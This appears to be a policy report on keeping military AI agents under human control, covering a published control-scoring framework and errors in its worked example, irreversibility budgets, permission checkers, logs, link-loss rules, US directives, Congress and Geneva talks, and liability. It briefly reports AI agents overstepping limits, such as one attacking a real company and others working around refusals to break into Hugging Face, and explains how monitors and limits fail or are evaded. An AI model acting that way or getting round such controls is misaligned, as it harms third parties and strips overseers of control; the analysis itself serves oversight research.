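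How much time human decisions add depends on the task. A hundred people can't review an incoming missile any faster than one can, so a ship's crew has to rely on limits set beforehand. For planned strikes, many people can review different targets at the same time. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. If two officers each spent half an hour on every target, the reviews would take 340 hours a day, or 43 officers working eight-hour shifts. The first day's roughly 1,000 targets would have required 125 officers.

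Half an hour is only an example, since a difficult target can take days and a moving one may be gone sooner. But Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A force that saves that many people can assign a few dozen of them to check targets.

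## What limits could be built into the system itself?

Extra reviewers don't help when an agent is out of radio contact or acts faster than anyone can read. Engineers can instead build in limits, so that ordinary software blocks an action or ends the mission without waiting for a person to notice a problem. A simple limit, such as a list of permitted actions, already works well in civilian tests. The most ambitious published design would measure from minute to minute how much control people have, and restrict the agents as that control weakens. Nobody has tested it, and the arithmetic in its worked example is wrong. In war, an enemy who learns what triggers any of these limits can use it to stop the agent.

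### Six ways to lose control

Sahoo's Agentic Military AI Governance Framework, published in March 2026, is the fullest design so far. It lists six ways a commander could lose control of an agent and gives a measure for each.

| Failure | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent reads an order differently from what the commander meant | How closely its readings match the intended meanings in tests |
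| Correction absorption | The agent acknowledges a correction but barely changes what it does | Actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's assessment | The largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key question |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small steps add up to something nobody can undo | Total irreversibility of the agent's actions, compared with a budget |
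| State divergence | The operator's idea of what the agent is doing goes out of date | Time since the last confirmed update |
| Cascade severance | Agents treat one another's odd behaviour as a threat, and the operator loses the whole group | Share of agents that respond correctly to a test command and follow their last orders |

The measure for correction absorption is the Correction Impact Ratio:

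CIR = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour

A drone that makes 40 per cent of the change its commander ordered has a ratio of 0.4. To pass its tests before deployment, an agent would need a ratio of at least 0.9 on large corrections, such as an order to abort, and at least 0.6 on moderate ones.

The irreversibility budget caps the total of hard-to-undo action an agent may take before a person must authorise more. Every action gets a score from 0 to 1. Reading a database scores 0 because it changes nothing, and transmitting the authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. After t actions, the agent has spent

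I_C(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ),

where ι(a) is the score of action a. When this total reaches the commander's budget, I_B, the agent has to pause. It must also show the operator in advance how much its planned steps would spend. A group of agents has a shared budget as well, since eight drones could each stay within their own limits and still do a lot of damage together.

Sahoo then converts all six measures to a scale on which 1 means full control and 0 means none. The conversions for correction impact and the budget are:

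n₂ = CIR ÷ target ratio (at most 1)

n₄ = 1 − I_C ÷ I_B (at least 0)

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Taking the lowest prevents five good measures from hiding a bad one. The score determines what the agents may do.

| Score | Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Continue, with more frequent updates and test commands |
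| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Take reversible actions only, with the budget frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Hold position and protect themselves; a person must authorise anything else |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down |

Software separate from the agent would impose these restrictions, if necessary by taking tools away, so that the agent can't plan its way around them. Commanders would also check that the agent still obeys by occasionally sending control probes, which are harmless commands such as an order to turn a secondary sensor slightly. The probes have to look like ordinary orders, because otherwise an agent could obey them and ignore the rest.

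### Eight drones at a river crossing

The worked example is the hypothetical river-crossing mission, in which an enemy deceives three of eight surveillance drones. Each drone has a budget of 5 points, and the group shares a budget of 25.

| Minute | Event | Score | Lowest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 | Correction impact |
| 23 | Three drones accept the false data | 0.64 | Agreement with the operator's beliefs |
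| 28 | One drone only partly obeys a correction | 0.58 | Agreement with the operator's beliefs |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs | 0.71 | Remaining budget |
| 45 | The drones complete a scheduled update | 0.86 | Not given |

At minute 23 the score falls because three drones' assessments differ from the operator's. The drop warns the commander five minutes before any drone fails to obey. At minute 28 all eight drones switch to reversible actions only. The commander then resets confidence in the disputed assessments to neutral on the drone that failed to obey, and the drone rebuilds them from sources the operator has verified. The software traces the false data to its source and flags that source for the other drones. By minute 45 the group is operating normally again, and nobody has had to abort the mission.

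The reset would be hard to carry out today, because few systems record where each memory came from.

### Checking the arithmetic

The final score of 0.86 is impossible under Sahoo's formulas unless the commander adds budget. At minutes 28 and 33, the measure for remaining budget is 0.71. Spending only accumulates, so that measure can't rise without a top-up, and the overall score can't be higher than its lowest measure. The framework lets commanders top up a budget, but the scenario doesn't mention one doing so, and reaching 0.86 would require more than doubling the original budget. Without a top-up, the group would stay at the elevated level or below for the rest of the mission.

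The correction measure also changes its target partway through. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 appears as 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. At minutes 0 and 33, ratios of 0.92 and 0.88 appear unchanged, which implies a target of 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would be 0.40 instead of 0.58. A score below 0.40 would require the drones to hold position and wait for permission to do anything else. Sahoo doesn't define the target, so whether the mission continues could depend on which one is used.

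The budget is much stricter than its five-point limit suggests. Ten actions that score 0.1 each use up one point, which lowers the drone's own score to 0.8 and takes it out of normal operation. Once the drone has used more than two points, its score falls below 0.6 and the software freezes the budget. The drone therefore never reaches the hard stop at five points, and the commander has to step in to use much of the budget. The dashboard's budget warning, which comes on when less than 0.3 remains, would normally never appear.

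Two other measures don't match their definitions. The share of drones under control stays at 1.0 at minute 28, but it should be 0.875 because one of the eight drones isn't following its orders. The interpretation measure comes from tests that a panel runs before deployment, yet it falls from 0.95 to 0.91 during the flight. Sahoo doesn't explain how anyone would measure it in the air.

Some problems would remain even if the numbers were consistent. The belief measure counts every disagreement as a loss of control, even when the machine is right and the people are wrong, as happened on the Vincennes. The correction ratio compares only amounts of change, so a drone told to move five kilometres north that moved five kilometres south could score a perfect 1. Sahoo accepts that the measures need calibration, and no experiment yet supports the thresholds. A force could fix the formulas fairly easily,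 but it would still have to show that a low score predicts a real loss of control.

### Pricing what nobody can undo

The irreversibility budget is probably the most useful part of the framework, because approving actions one at a time can miss the risk they add up to. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a civilian version with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk $250,000 a day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the total risk averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept the total within the limit in every run, but it did so by blocking 86 per cent of the orders in the rush.

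This result assumed that the software priced each order correctly. When it charged half the true price, the total went over the limit in 32 per cent of runs. When the price alert also made money harder to recover, the total went over in 59 per cent, because the software had priced each order as if it were the only one. Mohammadi considers a simple running total like Sahoo's suitable for sparse activity under human supervision, but not for large groups whose losses are linked. The three drones at the river were linked in this way, because one false source deceived them all.

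Military actions are even harder to score than purchases. Sending a map reference might have no effect or might start an attack, depending on who receives it. *POLAR* (2026) gives written rules for recording whether another action can reverse the first or compensate for it at a loss. An action that uses something up or has effects outside the system counts as irreversible. Such rules would make the scores consistent, but officers would still have to agree on them.

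A force can also make more actions reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't reduce the consequences of a step that can't be undone, and that only changing the tools can. For example, the convoy agent's messaging tool could hold each movement order for ten minutes before sending it. This would give the logistics officer time to cancel the order, but the trucks would leave ten minutes later.

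An enemy could try to use up the budget with false alarms that each call for a small irreversible response, such as warning an ally. It could then attack once the agents had to stop. Separate budgets for different groups of agents would limit the damage. In Mohammadi's simulation, when one group misbehaved, another could do only 48 per cent of its normal work under a single shared budget. That rose to 89 per cent when the misbehaving group had its own smaller cap.

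### Boundaries in space and time

Limits on place and time are much simpler. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires both, while the 2012 edition had only a time limit, according to Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security. The directive excludes cyber tools and unarmed systems, so it doesn't set these limits for ECHOTRIBBLE or for an agent that plans convoys.

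Boundaries on where and for how long an agent can act limit the damage it can do if its goals drift or it misreads orders. They also stop it from doing useful things, such as following a missile launcher across the boundary or using a good road just outside its assigned area. An enemy who discovers where the boundary is can wait on the other side.

A time limit is harder to defeat than an area limit. A drone has to calculate its position to stay inside an area, so false satellite signals could lead it across the boundary or make it stop while it is still inside. A time limit requires only a clock. If the drone's top speed over the ground is 60 kilometres an hour and it must land after 30 minutes, it can't get more than 30 kilometres away, even if it miscalculates its position.

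On a computer network, a list of permitted addresses serves as an area limit. Such a list could have stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking the real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It would not protect a hospital whose records are stored on the same server as a military target.

### Permission lists outside the model

A permission list states which tools an agent may use and what it may use them on. Separate software has to enforce the list, because a planted instruction can make the model ignore a rule in its prompt. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) compared prompt rules with external checks, using four models on simulated office systems. A trial failed if protected information reached the agent or appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden action went through. The failure rate was 57.6 per cent with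 rules only in the prompt and 0.2 per cent with external checks.

The agents also completed fewer tasks, 60.9 per cent instead of 79.1 per cent. But they had broken a rule in many of the earlier successes, and the share of work that was both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, which has built the method into its own product. They didn't test limits that depend on time or on running totals, so the results don't apply to irreversibility budgets. In four cases an agent worked out a protected value it had never seen. A military agent barred from reading a unit's location might similarly infer it from fuel deliveries.

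Permissions can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, warn that a subagent may keep working after the main agent has changed its plan, and that a delayed message may go out after its approval has lapsed. Suppose the logistics officer approves the northern road at 9 p.m. and learns an hour later that it has flooded. Any movement orders still in the queue carry her valid signature, so the software has to check each order again just before sending it.

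Someone must also decide what happens after the software blocks an action. Asking the operator every time would add to her workload. *Sapien* (2026) describes software that returns the refusal to the agent, which can then correct itself. This interrupts the operator less often, but it could encourage an agent to look for a way around the rule, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. The software could call the operator after two or three refusals as a sensible compromise.

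An enemy can't use persuasion to get past a rule built into ordinary software, but it can trick an agent into misusing the actions the list permits. For example, a false report of a flood could make the convoy agent choose another permitted road where the enemy is waiting.

### Logs that the agent can't rewrite

Logs let people find out what an agent did and whether the other limits worked, but they don't block anything. In a tamper-resistant log, each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes or deletes an old entry, the next entry's code no longer matches. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log of this kind, designed to add less than a millisecond per event, which would barely slow an agent down. The log protects the entries it receives but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

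To find missing entries, investigators need a second record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email, and the mail server shows that the email went out. But the separate system that issues approvals has no record of an approval for that email. The agent's log alone would have made the email look authorised. For the convoy agent, an investigator could compare its log with the guards' list of trucks leaving the depot.

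The main drawbacks of logging are the storage it needs and the time people spend reading the logs. An enemy that captures a drone could also learn its orders and sources from its log unless the drone encrypts the log, and an enemy that destroys the drone can prevent the last entries from being sent back.

### When the link goes down

An agent also needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive has no specific rule for this, although the previous edition did. If the agent's response is fixed, an enemy can use jamming to end the mission without shooting the drone down. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that many small commercial drones hover, try to fly home or make an emergency landing when a jammer blocks satellite navigation.

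Under Sahoo's rule, an agent that misses an update may take only reversible actions until it is back in contact, so it can't make serious commitments on old orders. The Control Quality Score goes further, because the measure of how recently the agent was updated keeps falling. The river scenario doesn't give the rate, but its numbers suggest that the measure reaches zero after about an hour. At that rate, losing contact would by itself put the drones at the minimal level after 36 minutes and in the safe state after 48. Even with a perfect link, they would leave normal operation 12 minutes after each update, three minutes before the next was due.

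An enemy could therefore send all eight drones home in under an hour by jamming them. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random. Neither precaution would help much against an enemy who keeps the jammer on. In the river scenario, the enemy also gains even though the framework works as intended, because deceiving three drones gets all eight restricted.

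According to an article in War on the Rocks, American forces need autonomous weapons because they may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A weapon that stopped whenever it lost contact would be of little use there. ECHOTRIBBLE would be on a network with no outside connection, so it would be out of contact from the start.

A better rule would reduce an agent's authority in steps when it loses contact, with the commander setting the steps before the mission. A surveillance drone could keep watching for an hour and then go home. An armed drone could finish an attack on a target that a person had already chosen, but not pick another. A cyber agent could shut itself down at a fixed time. Brief jamming would achieve little, though long jamming would still end the mission. Nobody could warn the armed drone if civilians arrived while it was out of contact, so the commander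 should give it very little time to finish its attack.

### Widening the limits in stages

A force can start with tight limits and loosen them as the agent builds a record, as US Army Cyber Command is doing. The convoy agent might spend three months suggesting routes, then dispatch empty trucks, and only later dispatch loaded ones. An unexpected failure in the first stage would waste some of an officer's time rather than leave a hospital without water.

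This approach delays the benefits, and a good record in an easy stage may be weak evidence of how the agent will perform in a harder one. A patient enemy could also leave the agent alone during the trial and save its best tricks until the agent has more authority. The force therefore has to be able to tighten the limits again, which means keeping enough trained staff to do the work by hand. It also needs to know when to tighten them. Richard and colleagues list as an open question how much an agent's behaviour must change before a force should retest it, return to an earlier version or withdraw it.

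Some of these choices come before the first trial. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American AI policy group, warns that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. An army can still shorten a time limit then by changing a setting, but adding a separate permission checker after purchase may mean rebuilding the connections between the model and every tool it uses. A buyer who wants a checker should require it in the contract.

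## What do law and policy require, and who answers for what an agent does?

American rules on military autonomy would not require anyone to add a permission checker to the convoy agent, because the main rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, covers only weapons. The directive also leaves out software that ranks targets for an officer or breaks into an enemy's network. In 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive, committees in both houses of Congress drafted wider rules, and states meeting in Geneva agreed to work on an international instrument. By early December, none of these efforts had clearly closed the gap.

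The law of armed conflict already applies when forces use agents, but it binds people and states, and a program can't stand trial. If an agent misreads a lawful order and kills civilians, everyone involved may have good reason to say somebody else is responsible.

### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in 2012, and the Department of Defense adopted the current version in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by who picks the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets once activated, without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that guides itself to a ship an officer chose is therefore semi-autonomous. The same missile is autonomous if the officer launches it to look for any warship of a certain type.

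Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, holds that the standard doesn't require manual control, but does require people to be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, a 2026 commentary from the Institute for Law & AI). A commander who checks that an area of sea has no civilian shipping, then releases an autonomous weapon there for an hour, could meet the standard even if nobody sees the target before the weapon hits it.

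Some flexibility makes sense, since a ship's crew defending against missiles can't exercise the same judgement as an officer planning a strike on a town. But flexibility also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

The strictest part of the directive is its senior review, which requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and three to approve it again before forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the Pentagon's research chief for the first decision and its acquisition chief for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

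The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues would require another report when a waiver lasts longer than expected, since it might otherwise go unnoticed. The public knows much less than Congress. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

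### Agents that are not weapons

The directive can miss important decisions, such as how the Maven software ranked targets in the war with Iran. A missile fired at a target that an officer has approved is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review. Maven doesn't need one either, because it isn't a weapon. The directive therefore wouldn't require a senior review even if the Pentagon replaced its ranking software with a version that overlooks schools.

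The directive excludes cyber tools, so it would not cover ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's planned cyber agent, even though the agent would attack targets itself. The Army could therefore field an agent that has almost no human oversight without getting the approvals required for a drone that chooses its own targets. One argument for treating cyber attacks differently is that they are less likely than missiles to kill people directly, but that argument is much weaker if the agent could shut down a hospital or a water supply.

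States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether using a new weapon, including an autonomous one, would break international law. The United States has not joined but conducts similar reviews under its own policy. These reviews determine whether forces can use a weapon lawfully at all, but they can't establish that an agent will understand an order it receives later.

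The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June and review it every year. As CSIS points out, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon had apparently not published one by early December, though it could have issued one without publishing it. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of any change.

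Even if the Pentagon revises the directive promptly, the gap might remain. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, but doesn't require the Pentagon to extend the directive to targeting software or cyber agents. It does require all AI used for national security to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That requirement covers many more systems than the directive, but the memorandum sets no measure for it. An agent that an officer can correct only after it has attacked might satisfy the definition.

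### What Congress proposed

The National Defense Authorization Act is the annual bill that sets US defence policy. Committees in both houses proposed rules on autonomy in the fiscal year 2027 version, and their drafts differed in scope.

A section of the House Armed Services Committee's draft *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would extend the policy to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" operational decisions about force. That would include Maven. The section would require rules on approval, testing, human involvement and records, and a quick way to revalidate a system after changes. It would leave the Pentagon to write those rules within a year.

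The Senate committee's draft, finished on 10 June, was more specific. The Arms Control Association reports that it would require systems to let people supervise them, intervene and stop them. The systems would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and would have to give controllers enough data to monitor them and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that they work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and a central repository would collect records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee still largely supported autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

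The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop an agent from advising a president to launch one, or from helping to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill proposed a ban on nuclear targeting by AI, but the committee left that ban out of the draft.

Much of the Senate text came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and it also drew on one by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require designers to include a way to stop a weapon, but only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable.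 This wording matters because the Pentagon could argue that a weapon built to work without a radio link doesn't need a remote stop.

Other parts of Kelly's bill are stricter. The head of the test office would have to certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets without supervision, after an independent red team had tried jamming and deceiving it. A significant software update would require new tests. Operators could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal. The repository would also reveal errors before anyone died, by recording cases in which software chose a target against the commander's intent and a person stopped the attack.

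The table compares what the rules would cover. Kelly's bill defines force as kinetic, meaning physical, so most of its requirements would not apply to cyber attacks.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | House draft | Kelly's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that chooses and attacks its own targets | Covered | Covered | Covered, with certification |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Not covered | Covered | Covered, but without certification |
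| Agent that attacks a computer network | Excluded | Depends on whether "force" includes cyber attacks | Mainly incident reporting |
| Agent that plans water convoys | Not covered | Not covered unless it influences decisions about force | Mainly incident reporting |

Another bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2026 would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The "or" makes this definition much broader than the directive's, because a weapon system that selects targets would count even if a person had to fire. Software like Maven would still not count unless the Pentagon treated it as part of a weapon system.

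On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed, based on its own bill and the one the House passed in July. It is unclear which of the Senate's proposals on supervision, stopping, logs, testing, incidents and nuclear launch survived. The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which cover procurement and research, contain no general framework for autonomous weapons. They include narrower sections, such as standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones and requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed ships. Negotiators may have kept a general framework elsewhere, because the House draft put its version in Title XV, which covers cyberspace. The agreed text still needed votes in both houses and the president's signature.

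Any requirement for realistic testing would depend on the office that oversees it. Staff cuts had already reduced that office's capacity when the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted the cut and added the new requirement, the office would have to carry out both its old and new duties with a third of its former budget. More money alone would not be enough, because testers also lack methods for some of what the Senate asked for.

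### The Geneva conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, most states wanted to start negotiating a new treaty. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and the United States also opposed a mandate for binding rules. The states eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

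That wording goes a little further than the mandate they agreed in 2023, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", because they can now work on a complete text. But an instrument could be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force, and the consensus rule lets Russia, the United States or any other member block a strong one.

Supporters of a treaty argue that some decisions must stay with people whatever the technology can do. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict, and to limit the rest. Human Rights Watch adds that fully autonomous weapons would leave nobody to punish for an unlawful killing. Supporters also want shared limits before military competition makes restraint harder, since a government that limits itself alone may fear giving its rivals an advantage.

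Opponents reply that the law of armed conflict already prohibits attacks on civilians and applies to these weapons. American diplomats have also argued that better targeting could reduce civilian harm, and that a broad ban might prevent this reduction. Many officials doubt that rivals would comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some US military leaders expect to need lethal autonomous weapons if competitors develop them, while more states and campaigners are calling for regulation or a ban.

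Verification is probably the hardest problem for a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone waits for an operator's approval, and its owner can remove that step with a software update. But existing law is also hard to enforce, and states have accepted other treaties with weak inspections. A treaty could still affect what companies sell, what allies do together and what officers consider acceptable.

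Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russian or American consent, but a treaty without the largest military powers would not bind the forces most likely to use these weapons. States can also leave such treaties when a threat grows. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty.

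A new instrument might not cover most military agents. The Geneva talks have concentrated on weapons that select and engage targets. Unless states broaden that scope, an agent that gives an officer a list of targets would fall outside it, just as it falls outside the American directive.

### Limits set by developers

Directive 3000.09 applies mainly to the government, not to private companies, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI rules. But companies can use contracts to restrict how customers use their models, and can train the models to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over such restrictions in early 2026.

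Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to give up the two limits. After that refusal, the Pentagon had by June 2026 designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It is unclear whether the two sides have since settled the dispute.

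Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that mistakes could endanger soldiers and civilians. It did not object to all military work. The evidence supports its concern about weapons, since agents can behave inconsistently, follow planted instructions and misjudge what they are allowed to attack.

The Pentagon's main objection was that elected leaders and commanders, acting within the law, should decide how to use military equipment, and that a supplier should not have a veto in the middle of an operation. This concern is also reasonable, given that a content filter blocked some of Claude's briefs in the MA-Bench planning tests.

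However, a contract that permits "all lawful purposes" is only as restrictive as the law. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can revise it or waive the review it requires. After such a change, a ban written into a contract would still apply, but a promise to follow the law might permit much more. Yet a company can change its terms, a competitor can offer looser ones, and the public may never see the contracts. If Congress wants a lasting limit on autonomous weapons, a statute would be a firmer basis than a directive or a contract.

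The June memorandum decided one part of the argument in the government's favour. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed. CFR concludes that this settles who controls a deployed system. The memorandum doesn't determine which uses should be lawful.

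The rule protects units from losing their agents without notice. It also prevents a developer who discovers a dangerous fault from switching off the agent or installing a major repair on its own authority. The armed force has to act on the developer's warning, and bears more of the responsibility if it doesn't.

### When an agent misreads a lawful order

Suppose a commander orders an agent that controls six armed drones to clear a coast road of enemy vehicles before a relief convoy arrives. The commander means military vehicles, which would be lawful targets. The agent interprets the order as covering any vehicle coming from enemy territory, and a drone destroys a truck carrying a family, though nobody wanted to attack civilians. An operator had twenty seconds to stop the attack but was watching another drone.

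A criminal case is difficult without intent, because most war crimes under the statute of the International Criminal Court require both intent and knowledge. A commander who used the agent knowing that it would attack civilian trucks could be guilty, but one who honestly expected it to attack only military vehicles probably would not be.

Courts can also hold commanders liable for crimes by subordinates if the commanders knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But this doctrine requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and an agent can't commit one because it isn't a person. A court would have to stretch the doctrine to treat an agent like a soldier.

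The commander may still have broken a duty of care, which military law can punish even without a war crime. The case against the commander would be strong if the agent had passed tests only on roads without civilian traffic, or if the commander had ignored reports of similar mistakes. It would be weak if the tests had covered roads with civilian traffic and officials had certified the agent for them.

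Known error rates make a commander's criminal responsibility harder to judge. A commander who uses an agent with a small known error rate on hundreds of targets can expect some mistakes, without knowing where they will happen. Commanders already accept that some artillery shells will miss, and the law doesn't treat every miss as a crime. But they can usually estimate how far from the target a shell might land and check who is in that area. An agent's misunderstanding could send a drone to a different target. Lawyers disagree about when accepting such a risk becomes reckless, and whether recklessness is enough for a conviction.

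It is fair to blame the operator for not pressing the stop button if the screen clearly showed a civilian truck and the operator ignored it. But if the operator had six drones to watch and twenty seconds to act, they would be punished for failing at a task that few people could do reliably. Replacing the operator also would not correct the agent's interpretation, so the next operator might face the same choice the following night.

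The developer may know most about how the agent interprets orders, but American law gives military suppliers a lot of protection. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of the passengers sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit, holding that neither the government nor the companies could be liable for harm arising from combat.

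A 1988 Supreme Court decision also protects contractors from many claims about faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. An agent might not fit this defence well, because nobody can precisely specify how it should interpret every order. A developer who hid an agent's known tendency to misread orders would also lose the protection. Even if the defence failed, relatives of the family in the truck would still have to overcome the rule about combat.

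A developer could also reasonably say that the armed force had changed its product. The force may have removed refusals, connected weapons, written new instructions and let the agent accumulate months of memories. Investigators would need to know whether the misreading came from the original model or from one of these changes.

The claim against the state is the strongest. Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders. The drones are equipment those forces chose to use, so the state can't escape responsibility by saying the agent made the decision. The family's own government would not have to prove a particular officer was guilty.

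But it would have to show that the attack broke the law. An attack that kills civilians because of an honest and reasonable mistake may be lawful if the attackers took feasible precautions. Courts also need jurisdiction, which states often refuse to accept. After the attack on Flight 655 killed 290 people, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court reached a judgment, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Such a payment helps the families, but taxpayers fund it and nobody involved has to answer for the decision.

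Campaigners for a ban on fully autonomous weapons cite this gap in criminal responsibility as one of their reasons. Others point out that people also make fatal mistakes in war without committing crimes. Both points have some force. Using an agent doesn't make the state any less responsible, but it can spread the relevant decisions among so many people that no individual's part seems serious enough to punish.

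Governments could reduce that problem by assigning duties before a mission. Basumallik and colleagues quote a House provision that would require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The proposed Senate rule on logs would help investigators establish what those people knew. Neither measure would settle who was criminally liable. Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility" wouldn't either, because the bill defines it as a person's ability to understand and control a weapon. The accountability clause in the June memorandum makes commanders and agency heads answer for civil liberties, privacy and unlawful surveillance, but doesn't mention mistakes in the use of force.

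In the coast road case, the list of names would have to include the person who wrote the order, the tester who judged the agent ready, the official who approved its use and the operator on duty. Investigators would start with the commander and staff if the order never defined "enemy vehicles", or with the official if he or she approved the agent even though a tester had reported the same misreading months earlier.
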